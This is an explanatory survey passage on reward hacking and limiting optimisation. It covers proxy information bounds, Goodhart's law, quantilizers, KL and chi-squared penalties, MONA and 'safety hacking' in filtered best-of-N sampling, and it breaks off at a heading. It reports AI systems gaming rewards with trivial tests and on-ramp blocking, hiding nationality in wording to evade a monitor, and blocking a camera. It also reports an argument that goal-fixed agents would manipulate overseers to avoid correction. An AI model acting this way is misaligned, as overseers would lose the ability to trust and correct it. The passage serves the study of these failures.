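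Even this second proxy can mislead if the robot can choose its actions at random. If the robot always cleans only the attic, it scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, its average proxy score falls to 0.9, but its average true reward rises to 1.9.

The general theorem applies whenever the available policies include some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same score, they must rank all the policies identically. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the two sets of weights point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other, so the pair is hackable. The theorem still applies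 when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered, because small changes are still possible among them.

If the designer allows only a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that result and extends the analysis to agents that have the right reward but predict inaccurately. On large sets of policies, an inaccurate world model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, and even a finite list does not guarantee safety. This is a problem for the human power objective, because the robot calculates it entirely from its predictions.

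Unhackability is a very strict standard. A trivial misranking violates it just as a disastrous one does, even if the misranked policies are ones that no training process would find. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters if the dishwashing proxy undervalues that policy. They conclude that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They advise using learned rewards for training in a controlled setting and then checking the resulting policy before deployment.

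### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show that disaster is the usual result of strong optimisation, not just a possible one. In their model, an *outcome* is everything that happens, such as the complete record of a system's future observations. The true reward r* scores each outcome between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences, and the proxy r̂ approximates it. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

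Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the true reward that results when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something nobody would want. They set a safety threshold V† between these two values and call anything below it catastrophic. On this account, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence.

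Their first theorem gives the least information a proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent's expected true reward is to reach the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

I is mutual information, measured in bits, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. D is the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence, which here measures how far apart two probabilities are:

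D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The remaining quantity, p, depends on the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution, and that these rewards are independent of which outcomes the agent can attain.

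Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a special case. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0, and a random outcome is safe with probability V̄. Each outcome is attainable with probability p. This is equivalent to dividing the outcomes at random into 1/p groups and having the environment make only one group attainable. The agent then brings about the outcome in that group that ranks highest on the proxy.

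The designer does not know in advance which group it will be, so the proxy must rank a good choice first in every group. An uninformed proxy's top choice is safe with probability V̄, and raising that probability to V† takes at least D(V† ‖ V̄) bits. Because rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, so the designer needs at least D(V† ‖ V̄)/p bits to cover all 1/p groups. Letting the proxy do better in some groups and worse in others would not reduce this total.

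### Testing the bound with numbers

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline, V̄ + σ̄/2, of 0.01, the KL factor is 0.5 log₂ 50 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. The information required then depends on attainability:

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| Certain | 2.3 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 290 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in 10¹² | 290 gigabytes |

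The requirement depends much less on the baseline than on attainability. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the KL factor only from 2.3 to 9.0 bits, whereas reducing attainability by the same factor of 10,000 multiplies the requirement by 10,000.

The 290 kilobytes is about as much data as a short novel stored as plain text, but it is a lot to supply through comparisons. A person who chooses between two options provides at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them. At an attainability of one in 10¹², that minimum would be 2.3 trillion.

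Marklund and colleagues think real requirements would be far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, the KL factor depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe one takes only a few bits, even if describing it completely would take terabytes. The KL factor would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

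Attainability is also hard to determine, because it depends on how finely the model divides up the world. The paper's second theorem allows for some generalisation by sorting outcomes into known groups, called *cells*. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound is the same except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, which may be much higher than that of any single outcome.

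Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much in the software example. They assume that the environment involves no chance and that, in any given environment, the agent can attain either every outcome in a cell or none of them. These assumptions exclude some ordinary cases. For example, a cell might contain all the days on which a warehouse robot stays parked and work goes on as usual. Any one of these days, recorded down to the last sensor reading, is extremely improbable. But the robot can always bring about one of them by staying parked, so the attainability of the whole cell is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits.

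A proxy that ranked this cell first could be safe by Marklund and colleagues' definition, though the robot would do no work. The designer would still have to define "parked" and "as usual" so that a capable agent could not meet the definitions in a harmful way. The second theorem does not account for the difficulty of writing these definitions because it assumes the cells are known.

The bound is therefore most worrying for systems that might do things nobody foresaw. A designer who knows roughly what a robot in a fenced aisle can achieve does not need to plan for billions of other outcomes. The designers of a system much more capable than themselves would know far less about what it could achieve.

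### Whether models can generalise human values

If the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, learning that people dislike crushed hands does not help predict whether they dislike crushed feet. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work. Trained models easily make inferences like the one from hands to feet. The LessWrong post *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey to a computer what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they could not do ten years earlier.

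Language models also weaken the objection about quantity. In the theorem, all the information a proxy contains about people's preferences counts, wherever it came from. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already contain much of that information, so its developers do not have to supply all of it through their own comparisons.

It is less clear that such a model would remain reliable under strong optimisation. A system can represent what people want without being trained to pursue it. A learned proxy may also generalise well across familiar outcomes but badly across the strange ones that an optimiser selects, as in Cross and colleagues' example of the spike. The theorems do not establish how common such errors are, which is an empirical question.

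Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, objects to any approach that optimises towards a formal statement of values, including learned preferences and written constitutions. The paper draws on Hume's argument that facts about how people behave cannot establish how anyone ought to behave, and on Isaiah Berlin's view that human values are plural and have no common scale. If Berlin is right, the theorems are also open to challenge, because each assumes that there is a single true reward or utility function from which the proxy differs.

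### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Marklund and colleagues' theorems cover only *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. A *deontological* objective scores the actions themselves. For a warehouse robot, a limit on injuries per shift is consequentialist, while a speed limit near people is deontological. Training a system to imitate people is also deontological in this sense, because the system learns to act as a person would and gets no credit for finding a more effective way to reach a goal.

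Much of the promise of advanced AI depends on judging systems by their outcomes. A designer who does not know how to cure cancer can still reward a system for curing it, but cannot identify the right laboratory work to reward. An objective based on actions may therefore be safer largely because it keeps the system close to methods people already understand.

However, scoring actions does not avoid Skalse and colleagues' theorem, which covers any reward that depends on states and actions. For example, a robot that earns a point each time it stops for a worker may learn to choose routes where it will meet more workers. Imitation is safer because it aims to match human behaviour rather than maximise a score.

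Marklund and colleagues claim more than their theorems support when they say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. Developers train language models partly by imitation, and the rewards they train on are not independent across outcomes.

### Updating the proxy as the agent works

The theorems about outcomes also assume that the proxy stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues accept that keeping it fixed is clearly not the best approach. A designer could give feedback while watching the agent, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of or learn people's preferences from its surroundings. They leave open whether such updating can prevent catastrophe.

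Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how updating could work in their model. The designer compares the attributes by *sensitivity*, the utility gained per extra unit of resources spent on each. In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and quality but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so a proxy based on the first two works well. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop the system.

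They prove that repeated updates of this kind keep improving true utility until the leading sensitivities are equal. This result requires that the system not waste resources and that it change the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond. If the system may waste resources, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately. The designer also has to know how much the attributes omitted from the proxy matter.

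In their model, the robot could also hold every omitted attribute constant, as an ideal impact penalty might. In the example, this would prevent the loss but also any gain, because diversity and well-being at 7 each already use 98 of the 100 units. Combining the two methods works better. If the designer keeps choosing the most and least sensitive attributes for the proxy while the robot holds the others constant, the system eventually reaches the best possible state.

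Updating the proxy looks even more promising under a less demanding standard than unhackability. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) counts a proxy as hackable only if maximising it gives less true reward than a reference policy does. The paper proves that its repaired proxy is not hackable by this definition, although the proxy may still rank many policies wrongly.

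Any such method depends on the agent letting people make the updates. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent that regards its goal as settled has a reason to make human intervention less likely, because people might change the goal. This applies even to a correctly specified goal of maximising human welfare. Harming the whole population would defeat that goal, but manipulating the few people who can override the system might reduce total welfare very little. The incentive can reverse if the agent is uncertain about its objective, since human intervention then gives it useful information. That supports Russell's proposal to build machines with this uncertainty, though Clark notes that researchers dispute how common agents with settled goals will be.

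### What training actually produces

An agent that perfectly maximises its proxy is also an idealisation. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because the network may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are finite, and the search stops before it finds the best available settings. So what the trained system does differs from the objective, which itself differs from the developer's intention.

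This second gap could make the theorems less worrying. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system does not explicitly optimise an objective in use, although it might behave as if it did. Maier and colleagues consider the gap a reason for more worry, because they see it as a further error that more optimisation could magnify.

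Their argument relies on mathematical work on Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error and prove that the effect of strong optimisation depends on how often very large errors occur. They call the law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it is harmful.

Searching through more candidate policies can lead to a worse choice, even when the score used to choose is accurate for nearly all of them. Suppose the policies' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the score is accurate except that one policy in a million gets an unearned bonus of some random size in the thousands. The highest-scoring of ten policies will have a quality of about 9 on average. The highest-scoring of ten million will almost certainly have a bonus, so its quality will be only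 about 5 on average.

This example assumes that the errors are unrelated to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that the pattern can change. In some cases where the error depends on the goal, the goal deteriorates faster when extreme errors are rarer. The paper also identifies *benign* cases, in which the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the measure disappears.

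Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will become harmful, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They regard strong Goodhart as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity.

Their claim about the default is broader than the mathematics, which covers particular families of distributions. Developers who cannot predict the breaking point might still detect it by checking results as they go. But this would work only if they could notice and reverse the damage, and Maier and colleagues fear that a capable system would resist correction by then. Marklund and colleagues also favour limits, and prove that a sufficiently restricted agent can do better than the contemporary value even with a proxy that carries very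 little information.

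## Keeping an imperfect measure but limiting optimisation

A proxy that would be dangerous to maximise can still be useful if the system optimises it only partly. In the recommender example, partial optimisation raised true utility, and the loss came only when the system optimised the proxy fully. People who take this middle view keep the imperfect measure but limit how hard the system optimises it. Some would limit how far the system can depart from behaviour people already trust, and others would limit how far ahead training teaches it to plan.

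*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known evidence for this rise and fall. In its experiments, a large reward model stood in for people's true preferences, while a language model's answers were optimised for the scores of less reliable reward models. Past some point, more optimisation lowered the large model's score. This happened both when the language model was trained by reinforcement learning and when the highest-scoring of many answers was picked. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski and colleagues, 2023) discusses limiting optimisation as a remedy.

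In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute such declines to kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data. Superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the scores of these answers.

### Choosing at random from the better options

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that picks a good action instead of the best one. The designer supplies a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted behaviour, such as a human worker's. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of D, and draws one of those actions at random in proportion to D.

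No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

The designer does not need to know which harm the agent might cause. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. If one in a million of the plans that human traders make would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a one in 100,000 chance of causing one, even though crashes are not part of the objective.

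The result depends heavily on q. In the earlier example of faulty scores, policy quality was spread evenly from 0 to 10, and one policy in a million had an unearned bonus that put it at the top of the ranking. The table shows what a quantilizer would achieve with those scores if every policy were equally likely under D.

| Fraction q | Chance of picking a policy with a bonus | Average true quality |
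|---|---|---|
| 1 (no optimisation) | 1 in a million | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99 |
| 0.00001 | 1 in 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.000001 | Certain | 5.0 |

Moderate optimisation gets nearly all the benefit here, and the strongest optimisation does no better than choosing at random. But the best value of q depends on how common faulty scores are, which the designer usually doesn't know.

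The drawback is that a quantilizer almost never finds a solution that is very unlikely under D. If a human researcher has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a certain cure, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a one-in-100-million chance.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 5% of what people do is harmful and those actions score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses one of them half the time. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* therefore assumes that a teacher may forget some possible failures when writing the reward, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. According to the post, nobody can guarantee good performance without that assumption. A commenter on another post, *explained simply quantilizers*, says the idea fits best when the designer can easily specify a policy known to be safe but knows nothing about the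 cost except that it is never negative.

Over a long task, risk can multiply if a robot quantilizes each day's plan separately. Suppose a disaster happens only after ten days in a row of the same unusual choice, and people make that choice one day in ten. If people choose independently each day, they cause the disaster in one ten-day period in ten billion. But if the choice scores highest on the proxy, a robot that quantilizes each day's plan with q = 0.1 makes it every day, and the disaster is certain. If the robot instead quantilizes complete ten-day plans with the same q, the disaster is at most 10 times as likely as it is with people. The robot then benefits much less from the proxy, because it selects from the top tenth once instead of every day.

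*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. It adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds new agents. This resembles the subagent problem for impact measures. In an exchange on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a proponent of training AI systems to be risk-averse called quantilizers a cool idea but said that how to train one was an open problem. It is easier to approximate a quantilizer with a model that has already been trained, for example by drawing 100 answers and picking one of the ten best at random.

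### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Developers of language models already use a softer limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from a *reference policy* π_ref, typically the model as it was before this stage of training:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence of a new policy π from a reference policy π_ref is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π. The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times this divergence multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller β therefore allows more optimisation. The robot in the human power proposal chooses its actions by a rule of the same form, with a reference policy that makes every action equally likely.

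Unlike a quantilizer, this method puts no fixed cap on how much more likely an answer can become, because a high enough score can outweigh any penalty. The *χ² divergence* is stricter because it is the average of π/π_ref, minus 1, so it grows in proportion to the ratio rather than its logarithm.

Suppose a policy does something unsafe half the time. If the reference policy does it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is at least 2.3 bits and the χ² divergence is at least 24. If the reference policy does it one time in a million, those minimums rise to 9.0 bits and about 250,000. A χ² penalty therefore deters a policy from making very rare behaviour common much more strongly than a KL penalty does. For comparison, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 3.3 bits and a χ² divergence of 9.

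### When a little pressure beats none

A limit strict enough to prevent every harm might also remove every benefit. Marklund and colleagues prove that it need not. They start from the policies that achieve the contemporary value V₀, the best that is possible without information. P₀ is a distribution that gives each of these policies the same probability. The restricted agent then chooses a distribution P over policies to solve:

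maximise λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

Here λ is the optimisation pressure. Under Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law), for any limit K > 0, however small, on the information that the proxy carries about the true reward, there is a proxy within that limit and a λ > 0 for which the agent's expected true reward is higher than V₀. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies that looked equally good in advance differ in practice.

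A small example shows why. Two policies look equally good, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, so V₀ is 0.5. A proxy gives one point to the policy it favours and none to the other. It favours the better policy 60% of the time, so it provides only about 0.03 bits of information about which policy is better. With λ = 1, the agent chooses the favoured policy 73% of the time, and its expected true reward is about 0.509.

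The gain is tiny, and the theorem guarantees only that some gain is possible with a suitable proxy and a suitable λ. It doesn't guarantee that a designer's existing proxy will work, or show how to find the right λ. The restriction can also be very tight. P₀ gives probability only to policies that looked best given no information, and the KL penalty for choosing any other policy is infinite, so the agent can't choose one. If nearly all policies looked equally good, the agent still has a wide choice. Otherwise the theorem covers a much more cautious agent than a language model trained with an ordinary KL penalty. Marklund and colleagues accept that constraining capability also limits how much value a system can produce.

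### How strong the penalty has to be

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a formula for how much optimisation is safe. They assume that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward during ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. As in the work on repairing proxies, reward hacking means ending up with a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

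One of their test cases is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. The two are clearly correlated under typical human driving. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let traffic on the motorway move freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under human driving did not reflect this behaviour.

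Laidlaw and colleagues prove the following bound, which measures each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The new policy must do only things that the base policy has some chance of doing. If r = 0.8 and χ² = 4, the square-root term in the bound is 1.2. A policy that improves the proxy by 1.6 standard deviations then improves the true reward by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If it improves the proxy by only 1 standard deviation, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any improvement.

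Based on the bound, a designer could subtract a penalty of λ√χ² from the proxy, where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. A larger λ means less optimisation. The factor √(1 − r²) falls from 0.6 at a correlation of r = 0.8 to about 0.14 at r = 0.99, so a designer with a better proxy can safely optimise it harder.

The χ² term compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, giving less weight to later steps. The usual penalty in language model training compares only the probabilities of actions within each situation. Over a long run, the two measures can differ greatly. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy action by action, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and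 colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a general guarantee like theirs.

They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with higher numbers better.

| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
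| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did much worse than the base policy. Policies trained with the χ² penalty beat the base policy in all five environments, while the usual KL penalty made almost no difference in the pandemic and glucose simulations. The chatbot's whole answer counts as one action, so penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent in that environment. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two approaches to produce different results as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use.

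These results are somewhat optimistic, because the table reports each method at its best penalty strength, and choosing that strength required knowing the true reward. The pandemic result also shows that staying close to the base policy can limit performance. The best penalty tested, which was based only on the situations reached, scored −10.24, far below the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

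### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop training from rewarding plans that take many steps to pay off. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose what they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Instead of the return, a MONA agent learns to maximise:

immediate reward + approval

This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0 and adding a reward for foresight. That reward is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without observing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

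Suppose a warehouse robot could raise its delivery score by first moving a camera and then taking a forbidden shortcut. Ordinary training reinforces moving the camera because of the reward that comes later. MONA reinforces it only if that step itself brings reward or approval. The overseer has no reason to approve it, and doesn't need to work out what the robot might be planning.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about the action under review.

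In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. When trained with MONA on the same rewards, the model had a lower measured score, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

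In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the right answer matched nationality every time and matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

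The overseer must not base approval on outcomes. When the researchers had a frozen model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval, the MONA agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model used that signal in its decision.

How much MONA limits an agent depends on the size of a step. MONA does not protect against harm done within a single step, which is possible if the step is long or powerful enough. In the programming task, for instance, a model could write code that looks up the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than people can evaluate accurately, which may mean very small steps for a highly capable system. They also describe an intermediate version that counts rewards over the next M steps and ignores later ones. In a gridworld where an agent could block a camera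 and then collect a reward twice, lengthening the horizon generally improved performance at first but then led the agent to block the camera.

MONA can rule out strategies that are good for reasons the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. In January 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, and presented it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer check. They also note that it removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model might still follow a harmful plan for other reasons.

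### Safety hacking

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how optimisation can still lead to unsafe answers when a system chooses only among those that have passed a safety filter. The system draws N answers from a language model, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest score from a reward model. *Safety hacking* occurs when the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

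The failure has two stages. In *contamination*, the filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers. In *amplification*, the reward model scores some of these answers highly, so the system picks them more often than it would if it chose at random from the accepted answers. Drawing more answers raises the chance that one is both unsafe and high-scoring.

Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer that could pass. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one of its N samples is of this kind, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. This is about 10% for 10 samples, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. These are minimum rates, because the system might also return other unsafe answers that pass.

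The general result allows for competition from safe answers. For any score t, let a be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe sample. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking is:

at least (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

at most 1 − (1 − b)^N + (1 − a − b)^N

The lower bound is the probability that at least one unsafe answer scores above t and no safe answer does. The upper bound can be low if high-scoring safe answers are common. For example, with a = 0.1, b = 0.0001 and N = 100, the probability of safety hacking is at most about 1%.

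As the number of samples N grows, safety depends on whether safe or unsafe answers reach the very highest scores more often, so the share of unsafe answers that get past a filter is not enough to predict how safe the system will be. If unsafe answers reach those scores more often by a wide enough margin, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1. This can happen even if the filter and the reward model are almost perfectly accurate on average. In one construction, a single unsafe answer appears once in 10,000 samples and scores slightly too high. If the system draws 30,000 samples, it returns that answer 95% of the time.

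In a simulation, 39% of samples were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's errors varied five times as much for the unsafe answers that passed as for the safe ones. Among runs that returned an answer, safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192, while the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. When the researchers made the errors equally variable, safety hacking fell to zero by 32 samples, so a large search was not harmful in itself.

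### The language-model tests

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers. For each prompt, they sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and ranked them with a reward model called Beaver. They used a separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark to label which answers were unsafe. The table gives the rate of safety hacking among the cases where the system returned an answer.

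| Filter and reward model | 1 sample | 256 samples | No safe answer available | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard and Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard and Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma and Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The last two columns add up to the rate at 256 samples, apart from small rounding differences. With Beaver, drawing more answers made it less common for the system to have only unsafe ones to choose from. Safety hacking still increased because unsafe answers more often outscored safe ones. Beaver's scores kept rising, while a GPT-5 mini rating that took safety into account got worse. Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, reversed the trend, even though the answers and the filter's decisions stayed the same.

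The increases with Beaver are much smaller than in the simulation. Going from one sample to 256 added 4.3 percentage points to a rate that was already 9.1%, so in this test the filter's original errors mattered more than amplification. The exact rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, which makes mistakes. The tests still confirm that amplification occurs with ordinary models, and that the choice of reward model can determine whether more search makes a system safer or more dangerous.

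### Why a limit leaves the filter's errors in place

A limit on concentration can stop amplification from growing with N. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among all those that pass the filter. If the system's final choices have a given χ² divergence from a random choice among the passing answers, Wachi and colleagues prove that:

|probability of an unsafe answer − κ| ≤ √(χ² × κ(1 − κ))

With κ = 1% and χ² = 1, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most about 11%, however many samples the system draws. With χ² = 0, the system picks at random from the answers that pass the filter, and the probability is exactly 1%. The limit can't be tightened any further, so reducing the remaining 1% requires a better filter or a reward model that favours safe answers.

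The penalty cannot remove this contamination because it measures departure from the set of answers that passed the filter, and unsafe answers in that set count the same as safe ones. It restricts how strongly the system can favour any answers in the set, without distinguishing those the filter should have rejected.

Wachi and colleagues applied a χ² penalty in constrained pessimistic sampling, a method that also caps extreme reward scores. In the simulation, it kept safety hacking between 1.5% and 2.4% at every sample size and the true reward near 0.79. In the language-model tests with Beaver, its rate of unsafe answers stayed closer to that of a random choice among passing answers than the unrestricted system's did. With Skywork, however, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at 256 samples, compared with 6.8% for the unrestricted system, because the penalty also weakened Skywork's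 useful tendency to rank safe answers higher.

The theorems apply to a system that draws independent answers, filters them once and picks one, but not to an agent that revises its plan after seeing its scores. Wachi and colleagues suggest that repeatedly steering towards high scores could amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they did not test this.

### Who chooses the limit

With each of these methods, designers don't have to specify a perfect objective, but they do have to choose numbers: q for a quantilizer, the strength of a penalty, or the horizon and step size for MONA. The right number depends on how bad the proxy's errors are, which can't be determined from the proxy scores. In the earlier table, policies with an unearned bonus were of average quality, and a q of 0.001 worked best. If each of those policies were instead a disaster with a value of −1,000,000, the proxy scores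 would be the same, but the best q would be about 0.45, and even q = 0.1 would be worse than no optimisation at all.

*Embedded Agency* describes the acceptable level of risk as "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk", possibly until a sudden failure. The developer usually sets this level. Each time they loosen the limit, the measured score improves, but any harm may be rare or not show up in the measurements. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open whether a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it learned.

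Laidlaw and colleagues' formula gives a more principled way to set the penalty's strength, but it depends on the correlation between the proxy and a true reward that nobody can fully observe. A designer could estimate this correlation by having people carefully assess a sample of the base policy's behaviour, which is far easier than assessing everything an optimised policy might do. A small error in the estimate can still matter. If the designer believes the correlation is 0.99 when it is really 0.9, the penalty is only about a third as strong as the formula requires.

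*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes limiting optimisation according to measured uncertainty. The agent gives less weight to a reward when learned estimates of an action's value disagree, or when human ratings of it do. In simulated grids and robot-control tasks, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, although the human ratings were synthetic. The method assumes that the proxy is most wrong where uncertainty is highest, so it would give full weight to a mistaken reward if every estimate and rater shared the mistake, for example by missing the same harm.

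A developer could also loosen the limit in small steps and check the results against an independent measure of safety. However, a good result at one level does not guarantee safety at the next. Wachi and colleagues caution that Skywork's favourable trend up to 256 samples may not hold for larger searches. Rare harms are even harder to check for. To be 95% confident that a disaster happens in fewer than one run in a million, a developer would need about three million independent runs without one, and would have to repeat them after every change to the limit.

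## Whether a discounted sum can state a safety requirement

A discounted sum of rewards can state one simple safety requirement, that a system never enters certain states. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that if a designer subtracts a large enough penalty for failure, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable. Such a policy also earns as much reward as any safe policy can.

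### When a finite penalty is enough

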